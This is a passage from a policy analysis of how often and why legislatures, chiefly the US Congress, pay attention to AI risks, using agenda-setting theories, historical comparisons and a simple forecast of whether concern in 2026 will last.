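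The two-week deadline answers the old complaint that OTA was too slow, but it is too short for a study like OTA's on missile defence software. The staff could include scientists and engineers on leave from other jobs, serving for up to a year. They would bring recent knowledge but would leave before learning what Congress had already considered, so an office meant to preserve members' memory of past debates would also need permanent staff.

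Other bodies already do part of OTA's work. The Congressional Research Service writes briefings, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) has a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics office. No statute establishes that GAO office, so in July 2026 the NSCEB, a commission on biotechnology, proposed a statute to do so in its *Tech FUTURES Act fact sheet* (2026). The commission's *Tech CONNECT Act fact sheet* (2026) also proposed a science adviser for Congress. Neither proposal had a sponsor then.

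The shortage of expertise matters more in Congress than in most parliaments. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* explains that in parliamentary systems, civil servants develop much of the policy, while Congress has to write its own laws. Members created OTA because all their experts came from agencies seeking funding from Congress. In *I Want My OTA* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists argues that AI companies now have a similar advantage because their lobbyists are offering members draft bills. One draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

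The Federation is campaigning for the bill, so it has a reason to make the gap look large. But in *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) it acknowledges that a new office would fail if members did not bring it questions. A senior House Democrat's remark to a reporter that learning about AI in depth would be "a waste" for committee staff suggests this could happen.

### Why legislators drop a risk

Congress may have dropped some risks because the technology disappointed. This fits the 1980s fears that depended on AI working, such as the fear of robot tanks. DARPA's test vehicle could barely follow a road when the agency cancelled it. It doesn't fit facial recognition well, because the programs were improving when Congress lost interest in 2020. It also doesn't explain why members paid so little attention to loss of control between 2012 and 2022, when AI was advancing quickly.

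Some risks stayed on the agenda under another name. European data protection law covered automated decisions without calling them AI, and American politicians discussed lost factory jobs as a trade issue. People kept some protection in both cases, so the change of name did limited harm. But a new name can also hide a risk, as when the 2003 clause left superhuman AI to experts on nanotechnology.

The closure of OTA explains less than the office's admirers suggest. Congress had stopped debating AI by the late 1980s, several years before the office closed, and OTA had never studied loss of control as a separate subject. The Federation has also kept OTA's reports online for decades, according to its statement *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act*. Legislators in the UK and Germany stopped talking about AI too, even though the UK Parliament has had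 its own science and technology office since 1989 and the Bundestag since 1990.

OTA's closure probably did affect Congress's attention to workplace monitoring. The office had estimated how many Americans were monitored by their employers, and after 1995 Congress had no staff whose job was to repeat such a study. Members could have asked GAO to do it, but only if they remembered the issue.

None of the three explanations fits discrimination. Hiring software still works, the problem has kept its name, and the agencies that enforce civil rights law still exist. The subject lost ground in 2025 because the Trump administration opposed the laws against it and European companies wanted more time to comply. People still campaign on both sides of the issue, so it could return quickly under a different government.

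Some risks also left the debate because legislators had dealt with them. Under the law debated in 2018, British insurers must pay the victims of self-driving car accidents even if MPs no longer discuss the issue. The 1987 clause has been forgotten but is still in force, and it would bind any agency that tried to build an automatic boost-phase defence. The 2003 clause is also still law, but it requires so little that the nanotechnology programme could neglect superhuman AI for twenty years without anyone having to explain why.

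## What sets off a surge of attention

Legislators' attention to AI faded gradually in the late 1980s, for several reasons. Surges of attention look more abrupt, and people usually credit each one to a single vivid event, such as Japan's computer plans, the release of ChatGPT or a researcher's resignation. Testing those explanations requires a theory of how subjects reach a legislature's agenda, and a comparison with similar events that no surge followed.

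### Three theories

The American political scientist John Kingdon published the best-known theory of how subjects reach the agenda in 1984, after interviewing more than 240 people involved in federal policy, mainly on health and transport. Officials notice problems through worsening statistics, complaints about existing programmes, or a crisis. Specialists meanwhile develop proposals, sometimes years before anyone wants them, while elections, lobbying and the public mood change independently. Mucciaroni's *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process* quotes Kingdon's conditions for a subject to reach the agenda: a problem is recognised, a solution is available, and "the political climate makes the time right for change". Kingdon called such a moment a policy window. It closes quickly, so it favours advocates who already have a proposal.

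Congress legislated on competition with China after 2018 but not on superintelligence, partly because it had few proposals for the latter. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes the strongest proposals as "thoroughly thought out, technically viable, and easily implementable".

The theory is hard to prove wrong, however. Mucciaroni points out that anything on the agenda is, by definition, something people in power consider a problem and are willing to discuss. Mucciaroni also thinks Kingdon explains when an agenda changes better than why, and neglects slow influences such as institutions and past policy. Researchers cite the theory far more often than they use it. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited it, but only 334 that were described in their abstracts as applying it.

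Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. It defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals possible harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. The definition includes the word "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand which events will change the agenda.

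*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, gives examples of both outcomes. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings also draw intense attention but seldom change the law, partly because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. Slow crises don't fit the definition well. COVID-19 dominated Congress's attention, but it was neither sudden nor confined to one place, and experts had expected a pandemic.

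Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed the theory of punctuated equilibrium, a name borrowed from evolutionary biology, to explain why policy barely changes for years and then changes a great deal. Legislatures can debate only a few subjects at a time, so they leave most to small groups of specialists, officials and interested companies. Such a group lasts as long as outsiders accept its picture of the subject. If that picture changes, new people get involved, their involvement attracts others, and a small event can have a large effect. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, Baumgartner and Jones (1991) planned a study of eight American issues across the twentieth century, including nuclear power, which the public expected to be almost free in 1955 and considered dangerous two decades later.

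They also distinguished attention that comes from enthusiasm for a technology from attention that comes from criticism of it. The AI surge of 1981 to 1984 came mostly from enthusiasm, since even people alarmed about Japan argued for building more computers. The 2023 surge was a mixture, and the surge of September 2026 came mostly from criticism.

Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) argue in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* that large policy changes do not need a dramatic cause. They compare policy change to a sandpile, where grains falling at a steady rate eventually cause a landslide. In their main example, American press coverage of crime, public concern about it and congressional hearings on it all rose together in the late 1960s. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The three trends reinforced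 one another, and the researchers could not say which came first, a difficulty that also faces anyone explaining a surge of attention to AI.

### What studies of AI have found

*Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) examines 63 US federal documents on AI from 2016 to 2020, about 2,300 pages, and records the events they mentioned as reasons to act. Nearly 96% of these events were what Schiff calls traditional, such as technical advances, victories in games, military developments and moves by rival countries. The rest were scandals, disasters and protests, which only 10 documents mentioned, although the period included a fatal self-driving car crash and well-publicised errors in facial recognition. Warnings by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk also hardly appeared.

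Schiff's study is good evidence of how officials justified AI policy, but weaker evidence about Congress. Most of the documents came from the executive branch, whose agencies may be less inclined than legislators to cite a scandal. House committees held several hearings on facial recognition in this period, partly because of the technology's errors. Schiff also sorted the passages alone and used a looser definition of a focusing event than Birkland's.

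*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) examines whether members of Congress follow the public. It compares, week by week, 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. When public tweeting rose by one standard deviation, a typical-sized swing, members posted about 1.5 more tweets that week, which Schiff puts at 22.4% above the baseline. A similar rise in *Times* coverage went with a 13.1% increase. Changes in the other direction were smaller, with more tweets by members going with 8.5% more *Times* articles and 2.4% more public tweets.

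The baseline in the first figure is 6.7 congressional tweets a week, but 1,477 tweets over three years average more than nine a week. Against that average, the increase would be about 16%. The link was clear for tweets about AI and the economy, but not statistically significant for those about ethics or competition with other countries. Competition still rose from almost none of the members' AI tweets to about a quarter of them over the three years, so members probably got their interest in China from somewhere else, such as defence officials and commissions.

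Schiff cautions that these results do not prove causation. A news event could have prompted the public and Congress to post in the same week. The public also led in a second analysis, which allowed for delays of up to two weeks and included all three groups at once. In that analysis, the public accounted for only 9% to 10% of the variation in Congress's attention. People who tweet with #AI are a small and unusual part of the public, and tweeting is one of the easiest ways for legislators to give an issue attention.

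Schiff also ran an experiment, so the researchers controlled who received what. According to *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, they and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices a story about AI, expert information, or background on the organisation. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that stories worked as well as expert information. This helps to explain why Coxon's account of working at two AI companies could reach members who had ignored technical reports. But the experiment measured how offices responded to an email, and a legislature needs much more than that to hold hearings.

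### Five possible triggers

None of these studies covers the surges of 2023 or 2026, so the table compares five possible triggers with the history of all four surges. The last column lists cases in which something similar happened without a general surge.

| Possible trigger | 1981–84 | 2016–18 | 2023 | September 2026 | No general surge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign rival | Strong: Japan | Strong from mid-2017: China | In the background | In the background | China, 2021–22 |
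| Product the public can use | None | Weak: voice assistants | Strong: ChatGPT | In the background | Voice assistants, 2011–15 |
| Warning from insiders | Researchers, about Japan | Little effect | Several, after ChatGPT | Strong: Coxon | 2000, 2014, 2024 |
| Visible harm | None from AI | Uber death, in 2018 | Mostly predicted | Break-in at Hugging Face | Suicides after chatbot use, 2025 |
| Prepared member or committee | House science committee | Delvaux, Hurd | Commons science committee, Lieu | Sponsors of several bills | Sherman, 2003–08 |

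A foreign rival, Japan, is the clearest trigger in the record. After Japan's announcement in October 1981, Britain had a committee working on a response in 1982, and Congress held its main hearings in 1983. China explains the start of the next surge less well, because Delvaux's draft on robots, a report by the Commons science committee and Cruz's hearing all came in 2016, before China published its AI plan in July 2017.

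China has also been a rival every year since, but congressional attention to AI has risen and fallen. For example, fewer witnesses testified to Congress about AI in 2021–22 than in the previous two years. Rivalry therefore explains what Congress funds better than when a surge begins.

**A product the public can use.** The best comparison is between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which used closely related technology. Congress took little notice of GPT-3, which most people could not try at first, but legislators were soon trying ChatGPT, which was open to anyone. Kingdon included "the personal experience of a policy maker" among the things he thought could draw attention to a problem (quoted in DeLeo and colleagues). Deep Blue's chess victory in 1997 was a bigger spectacle than GPT-3, but legislators could not try it themselves, and it too had little effect on Congress.

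The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had also improved the model, and GPT-3 came out during a pandemic, when Congress had other things to do. Access to a product also does not keep members alarmed. Chatbots had far more users in 2025 than in 2023, yet R Street's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) contrasts the "far more fear-based" debate of 2023 with a calmer one two years later. R Street opposes heavy regulation, so its description is not neutral, but the hearings did become calmer. The 2023 surge probably happened because millions of people started using the product at once.

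Warnings from insiders have a poor record of setting off surges of attention. Bill Joy's in 2000, Hawking's and Musk's in 2014 and William Saunders's in 2024 changed little. Musk's appeal to the governors in 2017 and the open letter of 2023 came when attention was already rising. Only Coxon's warning came immediately before a sharp rise.

Coxon had an advantage over Hawking, who had no part in building AI. Colleagues and three chief executives also lent support within a week, so it is impossible to say how much the post would have achieved alone.

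**A visible harm.** Birkland's theory that sudden, harmful events draw attention to an issue fits AI poorly. Three of the four surges began without any conspicuous damage from AI. The release of ChatGPT was sudden, but it wasn't a disaster. The death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber came when the surge of 2016 to 2018 was well under way, so it cannot have started the wider debate.

The break-in at Hugging Face comes closest to Birkland's definition, since it was sudden, rare and a sign of possible future harm. Members said much less about it in the summer than they did after Coxon's post, though Congress was in recess for part of that time. Another possible explanation is that single events tend not to open a policy window, and that experience of a problem usually has to accumulate first, as DeLeo and colleagues report. On that view, Coxon's post gave members a reason to talk about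 incidents that already worried them.

Harm to identifiable people has had a narrower effect. Suicides after chatbot use led to a Senate hearing and bills on companion chatbots, and sexual deepfakes led to the Take It Down Act. In both cases legislators addressed the specific harm but did not go on to debate AI more generally.

All four surges had at least one prepared member or committee. In Britain, the Commons science committee opened its inquiry into AI governance in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, so its members heard a warning about extinction early. Several bills on advanced AI were already circulating in September 2026. But Brad Sherman was better prepared than almost anyone in 2003, and he got only one clause into a nanotechnology law. Preparation seems to determine what legislators do with a surge more than whether one begins.

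This possible explanation is also the hardest to test. Congress has 535 voting members, and after any surge it is usually possible to find one who had already been working on the subject. Mucciaroni's complaint about Kingdon applies here too, because an explanation has little value if people can always find evidence for it.

### What four surges can and cannot establish

Japan, ChatGPT and Coxon's post are the strongest candidates for a main trigger, but each is supported by only one surge. No single event set off the surge of 2016 to 2018. It followed years of progress in neural networks, rising news coverage and a series of official reports, which looks more like the sandpile than a shock. Five triggers, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, but there are only four cases, so many explanations fit them equally well.

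The cases are not independent either. Senators acted in 2023 partly because they regretted their slowness on social media, and several of the bills available in 2026 came out of the debate that began in 2023. The 2023 and 2026 surges may even be parts of one long surge, since committees kept calling witnesses on AI in between. No annual count yet covers September 2026. Anyone who rates a trigger's strength also knows whether attention followed, which makes it easy to call an event important for that reason.

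Given those limits, it is easier to rule out explanations for surges than to confirm them. AI victories in games and warnings from famous scientists have both occurred without a surge, so neither is enough to start one. Harm is not necessary, since surges have begun without it. A sudden event may draw more attention when members can experience it themselves or when insiders confirm it, but only two cases support this.

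A better test would start with a list of events compiled from the newspapers of each period by people who did not know which ones legislators took up. They would rate each event for suddenness, harm, public access and the standing of whoever raised the alarm. The list would need to include forgotten product launches and ignored warnings as well as famous ones. Researchers could then compare the ratings with monthly counts of speeches and hearings from 1980 onwards, found by searching for the technical terms used in each decade.

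DeLeo and colleagues did something similar for epidemics. They counted mentions of COVID-19, SARS, Ebola and two kinds of influenza in the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times*, quarter by quarter from 1995 to 2020, and compared them with the number of cases. This let them compare COVID-19 with outbreaks that Congress had largely ignored. AI has no equivalent of a case count. Databases of AI incidents exist, but people report more incidents when the subject is in the news, so a rise in reports could result from attention instead of causing it.

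Comparing countries would help separate ChatGPT's effect from that of local politics, because ChatGPT reached many countries within days. Chueri and Törnberg's collection of speeches from 33 parliaments begins in January 2023, a month too late to show the change. Extending it back a few years would show whether attention rose everywhere at once. If it did, ChatGPT was probably the main cause. If attention rose first in parliaments that already had an AI committee, preparation matters more than the American record suggests.

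## How long legislative concern lasts

Congress usually needs more than a year to pass a major law, so passing one on AI requires members to stay interested well after a surge of attention begins. In a 1972 essay on the environment, reproduced at length in the blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), the American economist Anthony Downs argued that public attention to most domestic problems rises suddenly, lasts briefly and fades while the problems are still largely unsolved.

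### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The cycle has five stages:

1. A bad condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but most people pay no attention.
2. Dramatic events, such as the American riots of 1965 to 1967, alarm the public. People also expect a quick solution, partly because politicians promise one.
3. People realise that a solution would cost a lot and demand sacrifices from large groups. Cars cause smog, for example, but millions of people want to drive.
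4. Interest declines. Some people lose heart, some feel threatened and avoid the subject, and others get bored, while a newer issue competes for their attention.
5. The problem gets little attention, with occasional revivals. Agencies and programmes from the second stage usually survive, so it still gets more attention than it did before the public discovered it.

Downs thought problems usually go through this cycle if they have three features: only a minority suffers from them, the arrangements that cause them benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they are not exciting enough to hold people's interest. AI fits this description only partly. Its users and investors benefit from it, but losing control of AI would hurt everyone, and new models and security incidents keep it in the news. Downs also thought conditions are usually worst before the public notices a problem, whereas the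 danger from advanced AI is likely to grow as it becomes more capable.

### Evidence for and against the cycle

Downs based his idea on observation. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested it by counting 2,071 changes to US federal organisations between March 1933 and July 1982. They recorded each time the government created, abolished or replaced an agency or office, and sorted the changes by subject and decade. Almost every subject had a clear peak. For example, 40 of the 74 changes in energy and 22 of the 33 in the environment came in the 1970s, which in their data run to mid-1982.

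They also found that activity was on average 66% higher after a peak than before it, which supports Downs's claim that institutions outlast public interest. But the average covers only five subjects, and one of them, education, peaked in the last decade of the data, so it has no later decade to compare. The five exclude housing, which peaked in the 1940s and had about 16 changes a decade both before and after. The count also treats the abolition of an agency as activity, and it tracks the executive branch rather than debates in Congress.

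Downs's example of a lasting institution was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which President Johnson had set up to fight poverty and which still existed in 1972. President Nixon began dismantling it in 1973, and its smaller successor closed in 1981. Some of its programmes continue, including Head Start, which serves preschool children. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment also closed, which Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, blames on Newt Gingrich, then House speaker. Programmes may survive better than advisory offices because the families who use them will defend them. A body that tests AI models would have fewer such defenders.

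Downs's boredom explanation is circular if the only evidence that people got bored is that attention fell. He also says little about how issues affect one another, though a war or a recession can end interest in almost anything else.

Downs's theory only partly fits the history of concern for the environment, his main subject. According to the blog Power Line, he expected interest in the environment to last longer than interest in most issues. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise and Fall of Ecological Economics* recounts that by the early 1980s the public was more worried about unemployment and recession, and that President Reagan appointed officials who wanted to undo environmental rules. Yet the Environmental Protection Agency and the main clean air and water laws survived. An article in Resources argues that concern for the environment had become nearly universal by the time most Americans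 turned their attention elsewhere, and people who agree on a goal tend to leave the details to their representatives.

### Four comparisons

Recombinant DNA is the closest parallel to the warnings of 2026, because researchers raised the alarm themselves. In 1974 biologists asked colleagues to pause some experiments that combined genes from different species, because these might create dangerous microbes. They agreed on precautions at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, and the National Institutes of Health issued similar rules for the research it funded in June 1976. Members of Congress introduced about a dozen bills in 1977, but interest had largely faded by the end of 1978 and none became law. New experiments had suggested that the risks were lower than feared, and scientists had lobbied against legislation. The funding rules and a 1977 ordinance on the research in Cambridge,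 Massachusetts, are still in force.

Legislative concern about nuclear power rose after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Congress investigated, and a June 1980 law required emergency plans around reactors. Most of the extra attention faded within about three years, though the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl revived it. More inspectors stayed at the plants. The government approved no new reactor construction until 2012, mainly because high costs and slower growth in electricity use had already discouraged companies from ordering reactors.

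The year 2000 bug had a deadline because many programs stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. A House subcommittee took up the problem in 1996, and the Senate created a special committee in April 1998. Congress passed laws to limit lawsuits and encourage companies to share information, and the federal government spent more than $8 billion on repairs. Few serious failures followed, and the Senate committee closed on 29 February 2000. Many people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated, though the repairs may have been the reason so little went wrong. Legislators who prevent an AI disaster could also be suspected of having exaggerated the danger.

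Congressional attention to climate change has repeatedly faded and returned. It rose in 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told senators that warming had begun, and again from 2007, when the House created a select committee on the subject. The House passed a bill to limit emissions in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. Republicans closed the committee in January 2011 after winning the House. Democrats created another in 2019, which Republicans let lapse in 2023. Neither committee could send bills to the floor. Congress passed large clean energy subsidies in 2022, but voted in 2025 to end many of them ahead of schedule.

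The two climate committees are a warning for senators who want a select committee on AI. According to Newsweek, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has a better model in mind, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, created in 1946. That committee could send bills to the floor and outlasted several changes of party control. But critics said it had come to promote the industry it oversaw, and Congress abolished it in 1977, two years before the Three Mile Island accident.

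### A naive forecast for AI

Legislative attention to AI surged in 1981–84, 2016–18 and 2023, and again in September 2026. A surge counts as faded here if attention falls below half its peak within about five years and stays there for at least two more. The 1981–84 surge faded by this test, since legislators had largely stopped discussing AI by 1988.

The other two did not fade, judging by the number of witnesses who testified to Congress about AI. That number fell from about 54 in 2019–20 to about 32 in 2021–22, then rose to 131 in 2023. It fell to roughly 80 in 2024 and rose again to 102 in 2025.

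One of the three earlier surges has faded. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary case of each outcome so that a small sample never produces a forecast of 0% or 100%. It puts the chance that the present surge fades at (1 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 40%. If attention peaks in 2026, the fading would happen by about 2031.

The estimate changes a lot with small changes in the counting:

| How the earlier surges are counted | Faded | Forecast |
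|---|---|---|
| Only the 1981–84 surge faded | 1 of 3 | 40% |
| The 2016–18 surge also faded | 2 of 3 | 60% |
| 2023 and 2026 are one surge, still going on | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Everything since 2016 is one surge | 1 of 1 | 67% |
| Any fall of a quarter counts, even a temporary one | 3 of 3 | 80% |

There is a reasonable case for reclassifying the 2016–18 surge, and doing so moves the forecast by 20 percentage points. About 14 witnesses testified in 2021 and 18 in 2022. If at least 37 of the 54 witnesses in 2019–20 testified in 2019, before the pandemic, then 2021 and 2022 each had less than half the peak number.

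Counting the four comparisons as faded surges would give a forecast of 67%, but they are a biased sample. People remember recombinant DNA and the year 2000 bug partly because interest in them ended clearly. Subjects that stayed on the agenda, such as cybersecurity, rarely come to mind as surges. The safest conclusion from the arithmetic is that a temporary dip by the end of 2028 is likely, and that such a dip would not by itself show that Congress had lost interest.

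### Why this surge might last

More than a billion people use AI, whereas few voters in 1984 had used an expert system. Private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to the AI Index, so AI will come before committees on energy, banking and trade whatever members think about safety.

The effects people worry about also reach well beyond the roughly 15% of the population that Downs had in mind. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data centre in their area and that 48% of Americans strongly oppose one.

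Legislators will still have work to do on AI without a surge in concern, partly because of the laws and regulations already in place. Besides the many state laws, the AI Index counted 58 federal regulations on AI in 2025, up from one in 2016. Not all of these restrict AI, and 28 came from the president's office, but members of Congress will have to deal with the disputes they cause. Three House members are also starting an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, though caucuses are informal and cannot send bills to the floor.

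A commission could revive legislative attention after it fades. Baird (2026) proposes a bipartisan one in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, citing the 9/11 Commission as a precedent. Congress created that commission in November 2002, received its report in July 2004 and passed a major intelligence law that December, more than three years after the attacks.

The strongest reason to expect the surge to last is that AI keeps improving. Interest in AI in the 1980s depended on machines that never worked as promised, and fears about recombinant DNA shrank as evidence came in. Each new AI model or security incident could restart the debate, and the evidence from the summer of 2026 made fears about AI look more reasonable.

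The public also favours action. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of adults hold that view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while only 8% think AI is developing too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten think it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. However, the pollsters interviewed people on 24–28 September, about two weeks after Coxon's post, when alarm may have been near a peak.

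### Why it might fade

Many people who want AI under control do not treat it as a priority. Gallup (2026) asks Americans each month to name the country's most important problem in their own words. From January to July 2026, no more than 1% mentioned computers or technology in any month, while 26% to 32% named the government or poor leadership. The July interviews took place before Coxon's post, but *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war still led voters' priorities in late October. Bernie Sanders told CNN that AI had become a major campaign issue across the country, though much of that campaigning was about data centres.

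Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. Labow finds that 23% trust the Democrats more, 21% trust the Republicans more and 39% think neither party can do a good job. A senator could see this as an opening or as a reason to campaign on something else. John Hickenlooper saw an opening, and told his party's two candidates for Senate leader that Democrats had a "two-year audition" before the presidential election, with AI safety as one of three priorities (Senator Hickenlooper's office).

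Opposition to AI regulation will be well funded. Thomas Massie, the Kentucky Republican who is leaving the House, argued that technology executives write their own rules and pay for politicians' campaigns, and wrote that he did not think Congress would "ever bite the hand that feeds it". McQue (2026) reports in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats* that Democrats will also face stiff opposition from the Trump administration.

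Competition with China gives members of Congress another way to be active on AI without limiting American developers. The public considers this competition less important than members do. Slightly less than half of adults call it highly important, while eight in ten say the same about human control of AI. Yet in December, limits on chip sales to China were moving through Congress while the safety bills were not.

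Legislators could also tire of warnings that come with dates. The three years that William Saunders mentioned to senators end in September 2027, and the dates given by Kokotajlo and Coxon follow in 2028 and 2030. Most of these warnings were about what might happen, so an uneventful 2028 would not prove them wrong. Many members would probably treat them as failed predictions anyway, as people did with warnings about the year 2000 bug.

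### Attention to AI and concern about losing control

Most reasons to expect attention to last apply to AI in general. Jobs, electricity bills, chips and children's safety can keep committees busy for years without anyone mentioning loss of control. The reasons to expect attention to fade apply more strongly to loss of control, which has no large group of current victims and would be expensive to prevent.

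In 2025, committees still called many witnesses on AI, but they had mostly shifted their focus from licences for powerful models to the dispute over state laws.

The same rule gives a much less hopeful forecast for loss of control. Legislators raised the subject in 2003, in 2016–18 and in 2023, and each time most had dropped it within about two years. With three cases out of three, the rule gives an 80% chance that concern will fade again. Without 2003, when hardly anyone but Brad Sherman was interested, the chance is 75%. But each revival involved more members than the one before, and the gaps between revivals shrank from 13 years to seven and then to three. If concern fades in 2027 or 2028, the pattern suggests it will return fairly soon.

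Concern about losing control of AI could also last as part of other issues, as Downs expected of problems that leave the centre of attention. Hickenlooper's letter mentions loss of control alongside young people's careers, energy bills and farmers' water. Van Hollen's plan combines safety testing with other subjects, including, Giella reports, the AI industry's finances. A broad package like this might get a testing rule passed, or negotiators might drop the rule and keep the popular parts.

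Existing counts would not show the difference. The AI Index sorts congressional witnesses into 12 subjects, including energy and national security, but has no category for loss of control.

### What to watch in 2027 and 2028

The thresholds in this table are judgements, chosen so that the two views predict different results:

| Date | What to check | Lasting concern | Fading concern |
|---|---|---|---|
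| End of April 2027 | Select or joint committee on AI | Has staff and can send bills to the floor | Does not exist, or can only hold hearings |
| End of 2027 | US bill requiring independent tests of advanced models | Has passed at least one chamber | Has had no floor vote |
| End of 2027 | Britain's response | The government has introduced an AI bill | Only an international statement of principles |
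| All of 2027 | Gallup's question on the most important problem | Technology at 3% or more in most months | Technology at 1% or less in most months |
| Spring 2028 | Number of witnesses on AI in Congress in 2027 | 102 or more | Fewer than 65, about half the 2023 figure |
| Summer 2028 | Party platforms for the presidential election | Both include rules for advanced AI | Only jobs, electricity and China |
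| End of 2028 | Federal money for testing models | Congress has paid for it in two budgets | Congress has authorised it but not paid for it |

The bill on independent tests is a better measure of concern about losing control than the witness count, which measures attention to AI in general. A review of AI hearing transcripts should also record how often members ask about loss of control and whether witnesses get more than a passing question on it. If the share of hearings with such questions fell while the number of witnesses held steady, that would mean concern about losing control had faded while attention to AI in general had not.

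If Congress passes a strong testing law in 2027, fewer hearings in 2028 could simply mean that members had moved on to unsolved problems. Oversight hearings and funding for the testers would then be better signs of continuing concern than new bills.

Members' activity in months without a new incident is the best evidence of whether their concern lasts, because they would hold hearings after another break-in like the one at Hugging Face either way.
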